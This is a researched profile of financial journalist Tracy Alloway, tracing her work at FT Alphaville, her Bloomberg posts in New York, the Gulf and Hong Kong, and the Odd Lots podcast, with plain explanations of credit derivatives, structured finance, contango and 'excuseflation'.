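# Tracy Alloway's career in financial journalism, from the Financial Times to Bloomberg's Odd Lots

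## What did Tracy Alloway report on at the Financial Times?

Tracy Alloway is an American financial journalist at Bloomberg, the New York news and financial data company. She is probably best known for Odd Lots, the Bloomberg podcast she hosts with Joe Weisenthal, which began in 2015 and covers finance, markets, economics and now artificial intelligence. Before the podcast, she spent about six years at the Financial Times, the London business newspaper, writing about how banks borrow and how they pass their risks on to others. According to her company biography, Bloomberg Media's *Tracy Alloway*, she studied international relations at the London School of Economics, then periodical journalism as a postgraduate at the University of Westminster.

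### Her posts and their dates

Alloway started at the FT as a reporter on FT Alphaville, the paper's finance and markets blog, and later became its deputy editor. She then became capital markets correspondent in London, covering the markets where companies, banks and governments raise money by selling shares and bonds. Her last FT job was US financial correspondent, covering Wall Street.

Weisenthal's memo to Bloomberg's staff on 30 January 2015, which announced that Alloway was about to join them, confirms that she held the deputy editorship and both correspondent's jobs. *Alloway named executive editor of Bloomberg Markets* (Roush, 2015) reprints the memo. It gives no dates for the posts, saying only that she had spent the past six years at the FT. Champions Speakers, an agency that advertises her as a speaker for hire, dates her arrival to 2008, the deputy editorship to 2010, the London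 correspondent's job to 2011 and the American one to 2012.

*Recessionist* (jamesup, 2008) supports the first of those dates. It is a lunch interview, published by the website Londonist on 20 November 2008, with Alloway and her colleague Sam Jones, who were both on the Alphaville team by then. The other three dates are plausible, but the agency is the only source for them. They are also hard to reconcile with Bloomberg Media's biography, which says she covered the collapse of Lehman Brothers as Alphaville's deputy editor. Lehman, a US investment bank, failed in September 2008, some two years before she took that post by the agency's account. She probably covered Lehman as a reporter, and the Bloomberg biography probably merged her Alphaville roles.

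The agency Champions Speakers also says Alloway started out in 2006 as a transport reporter at Bloomberg News, which would make her 2015 move there a return. Weisenthal's memo asking Bloomberg employees to welcome her doesn't mention the earlier job, which is an odd omission, though the memo was short. Bloomberg Media's phrase "almost two decades in financial journalism" would fit a start in either 2006 or 2008. The transport job may well be real, but the agency is the only source for it.

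### A blog inside a newspaper

The FT launched Alphaville in October 2006 for people who work in financial markets. Its founding editor was Paul Murphy, a former stock-market reporter. Subscribers got a morning email briefing, a blog through the day and, at 11 a.m. on weekdays, Markets Live, an online discussion of the day's trading. About two years later, the team added the Long Room, a message board open only to current and retired finance professionals. Collins, a former City editor (the British title for the head of a paper's financial pages), thought Alphaville was unlike what rival papers were doing online, which he described as rolling news, chatty columnists and stilted interviews between journalists who would rather have been writing.

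By November 2008 the blog published about 50 posts a day. The core team in London opened the office at 7 a.m., and colleagues in New York and Tokyo covered the remaining hours. jamesup found it funny that bloggers kept such hours, and noted that the days had grown longer since August.

A blog post can explain one clause of a bond contract to readers who trade such bonds, and they can argue back the same morning. A newspaper's news page has limited room and has to make sense to someone who missed yesterday's edition. Robin Wigglesworth, who edits Alphaville now, told Sword in *FT Alphaville Editor on engagement, contrarianism and controversy in financial services* that he reads the comments closely because he worries about explaining something incorrectly, though he doesn't mind being shouted at over an opinion. The blog's style under him includes puns, memes and sarcasm, and its tone may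 have been different in 2008. It has written for readers who know the subject from the start, since the FT built the service for them.

Few journalists then knew anything about the subject. Jones told jamesup over lunch that collateralised debt obligations had become "sexy", and jamesup added that such phrases had even reached *Newsround*, the BBC's news programme for children. Alloway's remarks were about national economies. She suggested that France would suffer least visibly, because it had been mediocre for so long that most people would not notice a recession, and that Britain was the worst place to be.

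In a 2024 Odd Lots episode, Bloomberg's *The Hottest Way for Banks to Get Risk Off Their Balance Sheets*, Alloway said she was glad the show had not existed in 2008, because she and everyone else in the market "were still learning a lot about how everything works". Weisenthal had covered the 2008 financial crisis for the website Business Insider. One theme of their joint interview with a cryptocurrency news site, The Block's *Tracy Alloway and Joe Weisenthal, Bloomberg* (2020), was how few reporters had followed the repo market, where banks borrow for short periods by selling bonds and agreeing to buy them back. The interview compared this to blind spots in coverage of the coronavirus.

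### The London beat, in units of $100

In London, Alloway covered European bank funding, structured finance, "collateral-related issues" and credit derivatives, according to Weisenthal's memo. All four center on who takes the loss when a borrower fails to pay. Neither Weisenthal nor Bloomberg Media nor Champions Speakers names any of her articles, so her subjects are much better documented than her individual stories.

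In market reporting, credit means lending and tradable debt, and the risk that borrowers will not repay. Bloomberg View's *Hovnanian's Weird CDS Trade Gets Weirder* gives a simple example. An investor lends a company $100 by buying its bond, collects $6 a year for five years and then gets the $100 back. If the company defaults after three years and hands over only $40, the investor loses $60 of the loan. A credit default swap, the best-known credit derivative, is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. In the example, the buyer pays the seller about $6 a year, and the seller pays the buyer the missing $60 if the company defaults. Neither needs to have lent the company any money.

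For a reporter covering banks in a crisis, the price of the swap is a running public estimate of how likely investors think each bank is to fail. A seller who expects to pay out $60 with probability *p* in any given year has to charge about $60 × *p* to break even. So a price of $6 implies a chance of default of roughly one in ten each year, and a jump to $12 implies one in five. Sellers also want a reward for bearing the risk, so these prices tend to overstate the danger.

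Structured finance pools loans and sells claims on the repayments in layers. In a pool of 100 loans of $1 each, for example, the bottom layer might absorb the first $5 of losses, the middle layer the next $10, and the top layer anything beyond that. If $4 of loans go bad, only the bottom layer loses money. If $12 go bad, the bottom layer is wiped out and the middle layer loses $7, but the top layer loses nothing. Investors can therefore treat the top layer as safe even when many of the loans are not.

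Collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, repeated the process. They bought assets such as the riskier layers of mortgage securities and pooled them, according to the definition used by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry into the crash. Pooling protects the new top layer only if the assets go bad at different times, and when house prices fell across the whole United States, they went bad together. By January 2009 banks, insurers and asset managers around the world had lost $218 billion on CDOs made from asset-backed securities. Alloway recalled in 2024 that from about 2008 to 2010 she read *Structured Credit Investor*, a trade publication, "all the time", and that it was then full of CDOs, mortgage securities and housing reform.

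A bank funds loans that last for years with short-term borrowing it has to keep renewing. If its lenders get nervous, they may demand collateral, which they can keep if the bank does not repay. They much prefer government bonds to mortgages as collateral, so the bank finds an insurer that owns government bonds and plans to hold them for a long time. The bank gives the insurer, say, $120 of mortgage securities and a fee in exchange for $100 of government bonds, which it uses to raise cash elsewhere. Flanagan (2012), in *U.K. Weighs Benefits Of Collateral Swaps*, classified these swaps as a form of secured lending and described the market as opaque but growing.

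The Financial Services Authority, then the British regulator, had noticed these swaps too. It observed in *Collateral upgrade transactions* (2012) that more and more banks were looking for ways to tap insurers' portfolios, and it issued final guidance that February after a consultation the previous summer. Such a swap does not remove the risk, because if the bank fails, the insurer is left with mortgage securities, quite possibly when nobody wants them. The bank's ordinary bondholders also lose out, because the $120 of assets they might have claimed is already promised to someone else. Central bankers on the Committee on the Global Financial System set up a working group on the rising demand for collateral in May 2012 and published its findings a year later in *Asset encumbrance, financial reform and the demand for collateral assets* (2013). If the agency has her dates right, Alloway held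 the London job during much of this.

### Regulatory capital trades

Alloway explained one part of her beat in detail a decade later, in the 2024 episode on synthetic risk transfers. She remembered these deals from when people called them regulatory capital trades, and she preferred the old name because it makes their purpose clear.

Regulators make a bank fund part of its lending with capital, largely shareholders' money, so that it can absorb unexpected losses. If the bank buys protection on a pool of loans in the right way, it may hold less capital against them, which frees it to lend more. Her guest was Michael Shemi of Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker that arranges such deals. He agreed with basically all of her account and explained how the deals are structured. The bank keeps the loans and its customers. It typically also keeps the first slice of losses and the safest slice, while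 outside investors take the middle slice and put up their cash in advance. On $100 of loans, the bank might bear the first $1 of losses and the investors the next $7. Losses of $3 would then cost the bank $1 and the investors $2.

Opinions differed on whether such deals were a sensible hedge or a way around the rules. Shemi argued that the older synthetic deals had allowed unlimited speculation, whereas here a bank insures part of the real loans on its books. The analysis firm FedFin was much more critical of a deal in which Citigroup shed the riskiest 10 or 15 per cent of more than $1 billion of shipping loans, through a structure reportedly built by the investment firm Blackstone. FedFin complained that the company taking on the risk had no apparent capital of its own, and that the real target was Basel III, the international capital rules written after the crisis. Investors who pay cash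 in advance cannot later refuse to pay, which answers part of that objection. But if they borrowed the cash from other banks, some of the risk has returned to the banking system. Alloway called the threat to financial stability "a very big debate" and did not take a side in her introduction.

London was a good place to learn about these trades. European banks had already adopted rules that tied capital to the riskiness of each loan, so buying protection reduced the capital they needed. American regulators also imposed a leverage requirement, which demanded the same capital for $100 of government bonds as for $100 of company loans, so protection did not reduce it. Shemi added that US banks had rebuilt their capital after the crisis and had little need for the trades, while many European banks were still short of capital.

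Alloway remembered talking around 2013 with someone she thought was at Citigroup about arranging such trades for smaller banks. The American market took about another ten years to get going. By her figures, total issuance was about $25 billion in 2023, and the average number of banks using the trades, around eight between 2014 and 2020, had since risen to around 37.

### The claim of "major scoops"

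Bloomberg Media credits Alloway with "major scoops on the inner workings of the world's biggest banks". Bloomberg CityLab's *Tracy Alloway*, a speaker biography for a conference on cities, repeats the line almost word for word, so the two amount to one claim. Neither version names a bank, a date or a story. The line covers her whole career, so the scoops could equally date from her years at the FT or at Bloomberg.

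The Citigroup conversation suggests that bankers talked to her about products they had not yet managed to sell. Scoops often begin that way, but a remembered conversation doesn't show that she published one, and the claim that she broke scoops at the FT remains unproven. Weisenthal did not mention scoops when he praised her as a new hire in January 2015, though he had every reason to promote her. There is better evidence that she knew her subject. He called her "incredibly smart" and told his staff that he planned to ask her a thousand questions about bank funding and credit derivatives that he had been too embarrassed to ask anyone else.

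## What jobs has she held at Bloomberg since 2015?

In a memo of 30 January 2015, which Roush reprinted, managing editor Weisenthal announced that Alloway would be executive editor of Bloomberg Media's markets coverage. She would work from New York, overseeing markets coverage on the company's new website and planning its strategy with Weisenthal. She has since led a team covering several markets, worked as a television presenter in the Gulf and run a news desk in Hong Kong. In 2022 she moved to Odd Lots full time.

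She had also worked at Bloomberg before. In the late 2022 Odd Lots transcript *Transcript: The Tracy and Joe Odd Lots AMA Episode*, Weisenthal recalled that Alloway was the first person he wanted to hire, and that her earlier time there meant "a little bureaucracy getting back". This supports Champions Speakers' claim that she returned to Bloomberg in 2015, though he didn't mention the year or the transport beat.

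### A markets site for people without a terminal

Bloomberg makes most of its money from terminals, the data and news screens it rents to financial firms. *Can Joe Weisenthal change Bloomberg?* (Roush, 2014) quotes Matthew Zeitlin of BuzzFeed, according to whom more than 320,000 subscribers paid around $2,000 a month each. That comes to about $7.7 billion a year, out of total revenue that Zeitlin put at $8 billion.

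By early 2015 terminal sales were growing more slowly. Digiday's *Bloomberg aims for broader audience with new site* reported that the company wanted its media arm to earn more from advertising and to help sell more terminals by making Bloomberg better known. The new site launched two days before Weisenthal's memo and replaced both Bloomberg.com and Businessweek.com. Bloomberg Markets, which was still being developed when Alloway joined, started as one channel on the site. Code and Theory's *Bloomberg Launches its Flagship Digital Destination* (2015), the press release as reposted by the site's designers, said the channel would grow into a brand with its own look, online communities and possibly a television programme.

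Roush, who taught business journalism at the University of North Carolina, told Zeitlin that Bloomberg was already "pretty well-saturated for markets coverage" and that he wondered who the new product was for. But most people interested in markets will never pay $24,000 a year for a terminal, and the product could serve them. Roush also thought many people at Bloomberg News, the main newsroom, felt slighted by Bloomberg Media.

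### The barrel of oil

In autumn 2015, while running the markets site, Alloway tried to buy a barrel of crude oil. The *New Zealand Herald* later reprinted her account of the attempt.

The idea dated from late 2008, when oil for future delivery cost far more than oil for immediate delivery, which traders call contango. Anyone with somewhere to keep oil could buy it, immediately agree to deliver it months later at the higher price, and keep the difference after paying for storage and borrowing. Some traders kept loaded tankers waiting off the British coast. Alloway and her colleagues at the time planned to do the same with one barrel, but they were too disorganised to manage it before the opportunity passed.

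By October 2015 US crude had fallen to about $47 a barrel, from a peak of $145 in 2008, and oil for later delivery still sold for slightly more. Alloway described her plan to a broker in a Manhattan wine bar. The broker told her that a barrel of oil would kill her, because crude gives off hydrogen sulphide, a gas that knocks out the sense of smell and can then suffocate people without their noticing. During a fishing-boat tour of New Jersey's oil terminals with the broker's clients, she asked a petrochemical engineer, who agreed. A state safety agency's guidance, which she looked up on her phone, warned that breathing air containing 0.1 per cent of the gas for a few seconds would be fatal.

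Alloway gave up her plan to buy a full barrel of oil. Storing one required good ventilation and solid insurance, and her flat had neither, she wrote in a passage quoted by Hackett (2015) in *Here's What Happened When This Journalist Attempted To Buy A Literal Barrel Of Oil*. She also doubted she could roll a drum of toxic liquid past the security guards at Bloomberg's headquarters. With the broker's help, she instead got a jar of crude from an oil inspection company. It came by FedEx and was supposed to be from the Bakken Formation in North Dakota.

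Alloway valued the jar of crude oil at 24 cents that day and 31 cents for delivery in March, a potential profit of seven cents. This ignored insurance, transport and much else, according to Marketplace's *Crude oil smells bad and could kill you* (2015), a summary of her radio interview about the story. If she counted the working hours she had lost, as her boss wanted, she was probably already losing money.

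The seven cents is hard to reconcile with another of her figures. She estimated that a full barrel would have earned her $2.25, which is about 5 per cent of $47. At that rate, the jar should have gained roughly one cent. She may have compared prices for two different grades of oil, or the $2.25 may be what remained after costs.

Alloway also did the trade in the wrong order. It is close to riskless only if the trader fixes the sale when buying the oil, but she bought hers before looking for a customer. The big trading houses didn't want an amount as small as a jar. Izabella Kaminska, a writer at FT Alphaville, was interested but brought in an oil consultant, who asked for an inspector's analysis and a certificate of origin. Alloway had only a FedEx invoice. The consultant joked that the oil was really Kurdish and under embargo, and told her the bottle was worth more than its contents. Alloway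 and Kaminska eventually agreed on delivery to the FT's New York office in March, with payment in virtual currency. Hackett and Marketplace covered the story in the first week of November, too early to report whether Kaminska paid.

The piece is comic, but its economics are sound. On a futures exchange, barrels of the same grade are interchangeable, and the higher price for later delivery looks like free money. In the physical market, that extra largely pays for tanks, ships, insurance and paperwork. A firm that already has them can profit from a gap of a dollar or two a barrel, but someone starting from nothing would spend far more than that on the first barrel.

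### Abu Dhabi or Dubai?

On 20 April 2016, Bloomberg announced a Middle East edition of its website, a television studio in Dubai and a new morning show, *Bloomberg Markets: Middle East*. Roush (2016), in *Bloomberg launching Middle East website*, reported that Alloway was moving to be "the face for Bloomberg TV in Abu Dhabi" and would remain executive editor of the digital markets coverage.

Accounts differ on which city she worked in during this period. Champions Speakers calls her a correspondent in Abu Dhabi, and an event biography by FreightWaves, a freight-industry news company, also lists Abu Dhabi among the places she worked. But when Bloomberg announced her promotion in November 2017, it said she would keep co-hosting the show "based in Dubai", which could describe either Alloway or the show.

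Judging by Bloomberg's own releases, Alloway was most likely based in Abu Dhabi and travelled to the Dubai studio when she was needed on *Bloomberg Markets*. Bloomberg Media's *Bloomberg expands media offering in the Middle East* (2016) describes a studio in Dubai and plans for regular live bulletins from Abu Dhabi. Its *Yousef Gamal El-Din Joins Bloomberg Television As New Anchor Of ‘Bloomberg Markets’*, which announced the show's Dubai anchor, describes Alloway as contributing from both cities. Her role also seems to have grown, from contributor in 2016 to co-host by late 2017. *Tracy Alloway (journalist)*, a copy of her Wikipedia entry, calls the programme *Bloomberg Daybreak Middle East*, which may be a later name for it.

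Champions Speakers' written profile places Alloway's Abu Dhabi job before her return to Bloomberg, but its timeline dates the job to 2016. The timeline is right, since Bloomberg's releases show her on Bloomberg's own channel that year.

The show aired at 8 a.m. in the Emirates, or noon in Hong Kong, and was meant to fill the gap between the Asian and European trading days. According to her Bloomberg Media biography, Alloway covered breaking news on air and interviewed several oil ministers, as well as the heads of Adnoc, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, and Mubadala, one of its state investment funds.

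### Two jobs called executive editor

Alloway also worked as an editor while she was in the Gulf. Champions Speakers says that in 2016 she became managing editor for cross-asset markets, leading a global team of journalists. Cross-asset journalists cover shares, bonds, currencies and commodities together and look for links between them. For example, when bond yields jump, shares often fall because investors can earn more from safe government bonds.

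In November 2017 John Micklethwait, Bloomberg's editor in chief, promoted her to executive editor. Roush (2017), in *Bloomberg promotes Alloway and Nagi to executive editor*, reported that she would "continue" to manage cross-asset coverage, so she was already running that team. She also took over TOP Live, Bloomberg's blog for live coverage of events. She knew this kind of work from her time as deputy editor of Alphaville, which ran Markets Live.

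She probably took on the cross-asset team in late 2016, but the exact month is uncertain. Her profile on Mesh, a contacts site, lists her digital markets job as ending in November 2016, which fits Roush's report that she still held it in April. Mesh is a weak source, though. It lists her cross-asset and Asian posts as current, years after she left them, and its job titles are so close to the speakers' agency's that both probably come from the same CV.

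Alloway became an executive editor in both 2015 and 2017, but in different parts of Bloomberg. The first title was at Bloomberg Media, the business that sells advertising and serves the general public. The second was in the newsroom under Micklethwait, where an executive editor apparently ranks above a managing editor. The order was less clear at Bloomberg Media, where Weisenthal, a managing editor, announced her appointment as executive editor and expected to work "side-by-side" with her. Champions Speakers describes the 2016 change as a promotion, and it may well have been one, even though the new title sounds more junior.

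### Hong Kong

Alloway next headed the Asia Pacific news desk, where she helped commission and coordinate Bloomberg's journalism across the region. Champions Speakers dates the appointment to 2018, and Mesh gives the month as September. She was in the job by March 2019, when the programme for a Hong Kong conference, Bloomberg Live's *Bloomberg Invest Asia* (2019), listed her as "Executive Editor, Asia News Desk". This was her third job with "executive editor" in the title, and she probably gave up the cross-asset team when she took it.

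At the conference she interviewed Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Mubadala's chief executive, whom she also interviewed while working as an anchor in the Gulf. Mubadala was the event's presenting sponsor. Interviews with sponsors' executives are common at business conferences, but they are likely to be gentler than interviews on the news.

Alloway also continued to write. Fortune's author page lists four of her Bloomberg stories that the magazine republished between 2019 and 2021. One, from September 2019, is about an index that JPMorgan built around Donald Trump's tweets. She wrote the other three, all from March 2021, with colleagues, including one about junior bankers at Goldman Sachs who were pleading for an end to 80-hour weeks.

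### Treasuries and Archegos, March 2021

In the last week of February 2021, US government bonds (Treasuries) fell sharply in price and became hard to trade. The gap between what buyers offered and what sellers asked for 30-year bonds was the widest since the panic of March 2020. This was alarming because Treasury yields are the benchmark for borrowing costs in much of the world. In *Wall Street still puzzling over why the $21 trillion Treasuries market went haywire*, McCormick and Alloway (2021) looked for the cause.

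Some analysts blamed bank regulation. Banks act as middlemen in Treasuries, buying from investors and holding the bonds until they find a buyer. The American leverage requirement covers government bonds too, which makes holding large stocks of them less attractive. Regulators had relaxed the requirement during the pandemic, but the relief was due to end on 31 March, and nobody knew whether the Federal Reserve would extend it. Banks that expect to need more capital soon have a reason to buy less now, when other investors are selling.

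There were many other possible causes. Investors expected faster growth and higher inflation, which makes fixed payments worth less. Trend-following funds were unwinding their bets, and an auction of seven-year notes went badly. Zoltan Pozsar, a strategist at Credit Suisse, thought the selling had started in Asia, where investors believed the central banks of Australia and New Zealand were leaning towards higher rates. It then spread to the United States and wiped out investors who had bought bonds with borrowed money.

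Pozsar did not think the market needed redesigning, because higher yields had already attracted new buyers. The evidence slightly supported him. Most of the fall had reversed within days, and JPMorgan's measure of how much investors could trade without moving prices had not dropped as low as in March 2020. But the market had also seized up in 2014 and 2020, which is frequent for the safest market in the world. McCormick and Alloway did not side with either view, which was sensible a week after the event. They took Pozsar's remarks from a then-unreleased Odd Lots episode, so the podcast was by then supplying material for Alloway's news stories.

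Later that month, banks forced the sale of more than $20 billion of holdings linked to Archegos, Bill Hwang's investment firm. Horta e Costa, Alloway and Hu (2021) reported in *A massive bet on highly secretive derivatives may have sunk Archegos hedge fund* that Hwang had built much of his position through swaps with banks including Nomura and Credit Suisse. In such a swap, the bank typically buys the shares and passes the gains and losses on to the client, who pays a fee and puts up collateral. The client can therefore bet heavily on a company without owning any of it. The same story, originally published by Bloomberg News as *Billions in Secretive Derivatives at Center of Archegos Blowup*, explained that an investor who owns more than 5 per cent of a US-listed company usually has to disclose the stake. Archegos may never have owned most of the shares, or any of them.

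Alloway and two colleagues attributed these details to people with direct knowledge of the deals. This sourcing makes the Archegos story more likely than anything from her FT years to be one of the "major scoops" in her company biography. But their shared byline doesn't show who found the sources.

### Back to New York

On 27 January 2022 Alloway announced on Twitter that she was moving back to New York to focus on Odd Lots. According to Mesh, the new job began in February. She also co-chairs two Bloomberg summits, in New York and Abu Dhabi, and sits on the board of the magazine *Bloomberg Markets*, according to Champions Speakers. She had co-hosted the podcast since late 2015, so for more than six years she did it alongside her other jobs in three cities.

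## How did Odd Lots begin, and how did it grow?

Odd Lots began with a three-minute preview on 4 November 2015, while Alloway was running Bloomberg's markets site. An odd lot is a trade smaller than the usual trading unit. Shares normally trade in hundreds, so an order for 99 is an odd lot. Weisenthal gave this example that month when he spoke to Wang (2015) for *Bloomberg TV's What'd You Miss?*. In Bloomberg's *The Odd Lots Preview* (2015), the hosts joked that investors usually pay a premium for odd lots, but the podcast was free.

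The hosts described the show as an "overflow area" for financial stories that did not fit the day's trading. Both spent their working days blogging, tweeting and sending out charts, and wanted longer conversations. Their first guest was Tom Keene, host of *Bloomberg Surveillance* on television and radio. His 22-minute episode came out two days later and covered topics from the risk of extreme market events to his favourite guitar. At the start of Bloomberg's *Episode 1* (2015), the hosts promised economics, finance, perhaps some politics and culture, and market structure, "which Tracy loves". Market structure means who trades with whom, through which middlemen and at what cost. It was close to what Alloway had covered at the FT.

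They had little idea what the show would become, as they admitted seven years later in the notes to Bloomberg's *Odd Lots Revisited* (2022).

### A side project for two editors

Weisenthal came to finance through blogging. According to Bloomberg Media's *Joe Weisenthal*, he started a blog called The Stalwart in 2005 and wrote for sites such as Dealbreaker and Techdirt. He then joined Business Insider in 2008 as one of its first editorial employees and rose to executive editor. Bloomberg hired him in 2014 to edit digital coverage. From 2015 to 2021 he also co-hosted *What'd You Miss?*, a daily television show about the close of the US markets, and he was once Bloomberg's news director for the Americas, according to the Milken Institute's *Joe Weisenthal*.

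In its biography of Alloway, Bloomberg Media credits her with founding the podcast. But Weisenthal says "we" when describing how it started, and both hosted it from the preview onwards, so it makes more sense to call them co-founders.

There is little sign that Bloomberg put much money or planning into Odd Lots at first. Peter Kafka surely exaggerated, though, when he described it in the introduction to his interview with Weisenthal, *Encore* (2026), as a project that no one at the company "knew or cared about" before it became a hit. Keene, one of Bloomberg's best-known presenters, appeared in both the preview and the first episode. In the preview he even made a business case for podcasts, saying that nobody knew how people would watch video in future but that they reliably listened to audio. But both hosts had other full-time work, and the theme tune, played on a Hawaiian guitar, came from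 a stock music site. Weisenthal told Hoffman (2026), in *Joe Weisenthal is not an AI doomer*, that they had put about five seconds of thought into the tune. Listeners now tell him never to get rid of it, though a few hate it, and he thinks it has mattered more than the show's name.

The hosts' other jobs also shaped what the show covered. Weisenthal told Hoffman that Bloomberg already covered the news thoroughly elsewhere, partly through his and Alloway's work, so the podcast could take up subjects that would never fit a news cycle. He gave the example of the Florida property bubble of the 1920s, which he thinks they covered in three episodes.

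The first episodes mostly support his account. In one from December 2015, a historian talked about Ray Lum, who traded mules and other livestock across the United States in the early 1900s. But several others were connected to the news. The hosts discussed 6,000 years of interest rates as the Federal Reserve was preparing what might be its first rate rise in almost a decade, and an episode about an early warning of the mortgage crisis followed the release of the film *The Big Short*. In both cases, they used the news as a reason to discuss something much older.

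### What makes a perfect guest?

Weisenthal complained to Wang in 2015 that financial television kept inviting back the same Wall Street strategists, who avoided saying anything interesting in case it turned out to be wrong. He wanted guests with a distinct point of view, preferably backed by their own research. He was talking about his television show, but he chose podcast guests in much the same way.

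One of Weisenthal's examples was Bill McBride, who wrote the housing blog Calculated Risk. McBride had warned about the housing market as early as 2005 and then, unlike many pessimists, changed his mind and wrote about the recovery. Weisenthal could not understand why McBride wasn't on television every week. Four weeks after Wang's interview appeared, McBride went on Odd Lots to discuss Doris Dungey, who had written for the blog as "Tanta" between 2006 and 2008 about problems building up in the mortgage market.

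Alloway also finds guests through her reading. In March 2023 she introduced Samuel Rines, a managing director at the research firm Corbu, as "the perfect guest" for an Odd Lots episode on company earnings. She had been reading his work since the previous year and had already written about it in the show's newsletter. Rines had developed his own theory by reading what companies told their investors, a source economists often ignored.

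The hosts don't seem to have a fixed division of labour. In the Rines episode, Alloway introduced the subject and moved the conversation through the argument, while Weisenthal tended to break in and ask how Rines knew something. When Weisenthal said he hadn't eaten that day, Alloway messaged him on the Bloomberg terminal about the turkey jerky he had just finished, and he corrected himself on air. Weisenthal told Hoffman that he likes to consult the Bloomberg reporter who covers a subject before inviting a guest. He still asks Alloway, who had run news desks for years, to identify that reporter.

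Weisenthal wants every episode to be sophisticated enough to interest people who work at banks and funds. He also wants other listeners to be able to follow it if they give it some time. These aims can conflict, since a definition that a beginner needs may bore a professional. Subjects like mule trading or stuffed toys partly avoid the problem, because few bankers are experts in either.

### Beanie Babies

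The third episode, from 23 November 2015, was about Beanie Babies, the mass-produced $5 stuffed animals that became a speculative craze in the late 1990s. The guest was Zac Bissonnette, who had written a book on the craze. According to the episode description in Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* (2015), the hosts wanted to find out why millions of people believed the toys would soar in value. They compared the craze with the other great bubble of those years, in technology shares.

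The comparison is useful because a toy is much simpler than a company. A share in a young internet firm is a claim on future profits, and in 1999 an investor could honestly argue that those profits would be enormous. A stuffed animal pays its owner nothing, so someone who buys a $5 toy for $50 as an investment can come out ahead only by finding a buyer who will pay more, and that buyer will need another one in turn. Once people doubt that the next buyer exists, little supports the price except the toy's value as a toy. The episode concentrated on the psychology of the buyers, which is left to explain the price when there are no future profits to argue about.

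The Beanie Babies episode gave listeners a way to separate two reasons for buying something, its future income and its future resale price. That distinction applies to property as well as shares. A single toy can't show that technology shares were overpriced, and some companies from that period eventually earned huge profits, which no Beanie Baby could. The hosts later reran the episode to close a series on financial bubbles, according to Bloomberg's *Revisiting The Strange Story Behind the Beanie Babies Bubble*.

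### Mayonnaise, chicken wings and inflation

In its biography of Alloway, Bloomberg Media says she "dug deep into mayonnaise prices" to help explain how inflation works. It gives no details, but in 2022 and 2023 she and Weisenthal laid out an argument about food prices that fits mayonnaise well.

In late 2022 Ken Jarosch, who owns a bakery in the Chicago suburbs, told Alloway and Weisenthal that when a shortage of rye flour or an outbreak of bird flu made national news, it was a chance to raise prices without many complaints from customers. His account led them to name this behaviour "excuseflation" in *How 'excuseflation' is keeping prices and corporate profits high* (March 2023). RNZ's *How 'excuseflation' is keeping prices high* (2023), based on a radio interview with Alloway, credits the word to both of them.

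To use invented figures, a jar of mayonnaise sells for $5 and costs $3 to make, so the maker earns $2. Bird flu then makes eggs more expensive, and the cost rises to $3.50. The maker raises the price to $5.50 to keep its $2 profit, and customers who have seen the news accept the increase. When eggs get cheaper, the cost falls back to $3 but the price stays at $5.50, so the profit rises to $2.50. The maker could then lose up to a fifth of its customers before it earned less in total than it did at the start.

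Rines called the strategy "price over volume", in which a company accepts fewer sales in return for higher prices. His best example on the podcast was Wingstop, an American chain that sells chicken wings. At one point wings cost about 125 per cent more than a year earlier, and the chain raised its menu prices repeatedly without losing customers. The cost of wings then fell by about half from its peak, which would have left it about 13 per cent above where it started. Wingstop did not cut its menu prices, and told investors to expect further increases of 2 or 3 per cent.

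Another of his examples was Donaldson, which makes filtration systems. It forecast that revenue would grow by 2 to 6 per cent, with price increases contributing 6 per cent. The company therefore expected to sell the same quantity as before at best, and nearly 4 per cent less at worst.

Weisenthal asked why a competitor would not keep its prices down and take Wingstop's customers. Rines answered that competitors could earn more by raising their prices too. When PepsiCo raised its prices, Coca-Cola did the same and lost a few sales. Alloway asked whether this depended on a few big companies dominating the market, and Rines agreed that it did to some degree.

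The theory is weaker on what companies intended, because a company's costs and prices can fit it without proving why its managers acted. Rines suggested that PepsiCo had raised prices elsewhere to make up for losing business in Russia, which had brought in about 4 per cent of its revenue. Weisenthal asked whether the company had said so. Rines replied that it had never said so explicitly, but that it had an excuse.

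To explain why customers paid, Rines pointed to rising wages and a large increase in US social security payments, which made people feel richer. That is close to the ordinary explanation of inflation, in which people with more money to spend push up prices, so excuseflation is better as an addition to that explanation than as a replacement. A news story might help a baker raise prices once, but excuses can keep inflation going only if new ones keep arriving, as they did between 2020 and 2023 with the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and bird flu.

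Despite these limits, Alloway had a good point about evidence. She said on the podcast that economists tended to discuss inflation expectations in the abstract when they could read a food company's earnings transcript and see that it planned to raise prices. That year, RSN's *Companies Are Keeping Their Prices Inflated*, a reprint from Vox, presented her explanation of price over volume to general readers, and the Revolving Door Project's *The Case Of Too Many 'Flations* (2023) retold the baker's story in a newsletter about media accountability. The group, a Washington watchdog, called the podcast "ultra-popular".

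The hosts have kept using food to explain the economy. In November 2024 they made "Beak Capitalism", a three-part series about chicken. According to the episode notes, the second part covered the shift from backyard birds to large poultry companies that pay independent contractors to raise them. The farmers often say they carry most of the risk, a problem much like the one in the bank trades Alloway once covered in London. A June 2026 episode used tomatoes to explain trade, with a guest describing where America gets them and why they cost more.

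### From one episode a week to 23 in a month

*Odd Lots* was still weekly in early 2019, when Bloomberg listed an episode on a 17th-century technology bubble on 25 February and one on how to analyse a company's first sale of shares on 4 March. Bloomberg later advertised new episodes every Monday and Thursday, and by 2025 the hosts were usually releasing two or three a week. By June 2026 Bloomberg's archive held 1,230 clips, including reruns and previews. If the show produced about one clip a week until March 2019, it must have averaged nearly three a week after that.

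Weisenthal says Odd Lots changed its subjects most during the pandemic. The show had already moved a little closer to the news, he told Hoffman, but shipping, trucking and semiconductors then became "partly our signature". Nobody had lived through such a disruption before, so every journalist was starting from zero. He saw that as an advantage, whereas Alloway was glad the show had missed the 2008 crisis.

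Covering supply chains also prepared the hosts for April 2025, when President Trump announced steep tariffs, or taxes on imports, against almost every US trading partner. The hosts had spent years asking who could find another supplier, absorb a cost or pass it on, which also determines who pays a tariff. One episode in Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* archive examined how Chinese manufacturers were responding. The hosts released 23 episodes that month, more than one for every weekday. Weisenthal called April "truly insane" because of the volume of news.

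In an article quoted in Roush's *The popularity of Bloomberg's "Odd Lots" podcast* (2025), Benjamin Wallace of *The New York Times* wrote that few media outlets had felt as essential as Odd Lots to understanding that moment. A Bloomberg spokesperson told him that the podcast averaged 1.5 million downloads a month in the first half of 2025 and reached a record 2.5 million in April. Downloads rose 52 per cent from the first quarter to the second.

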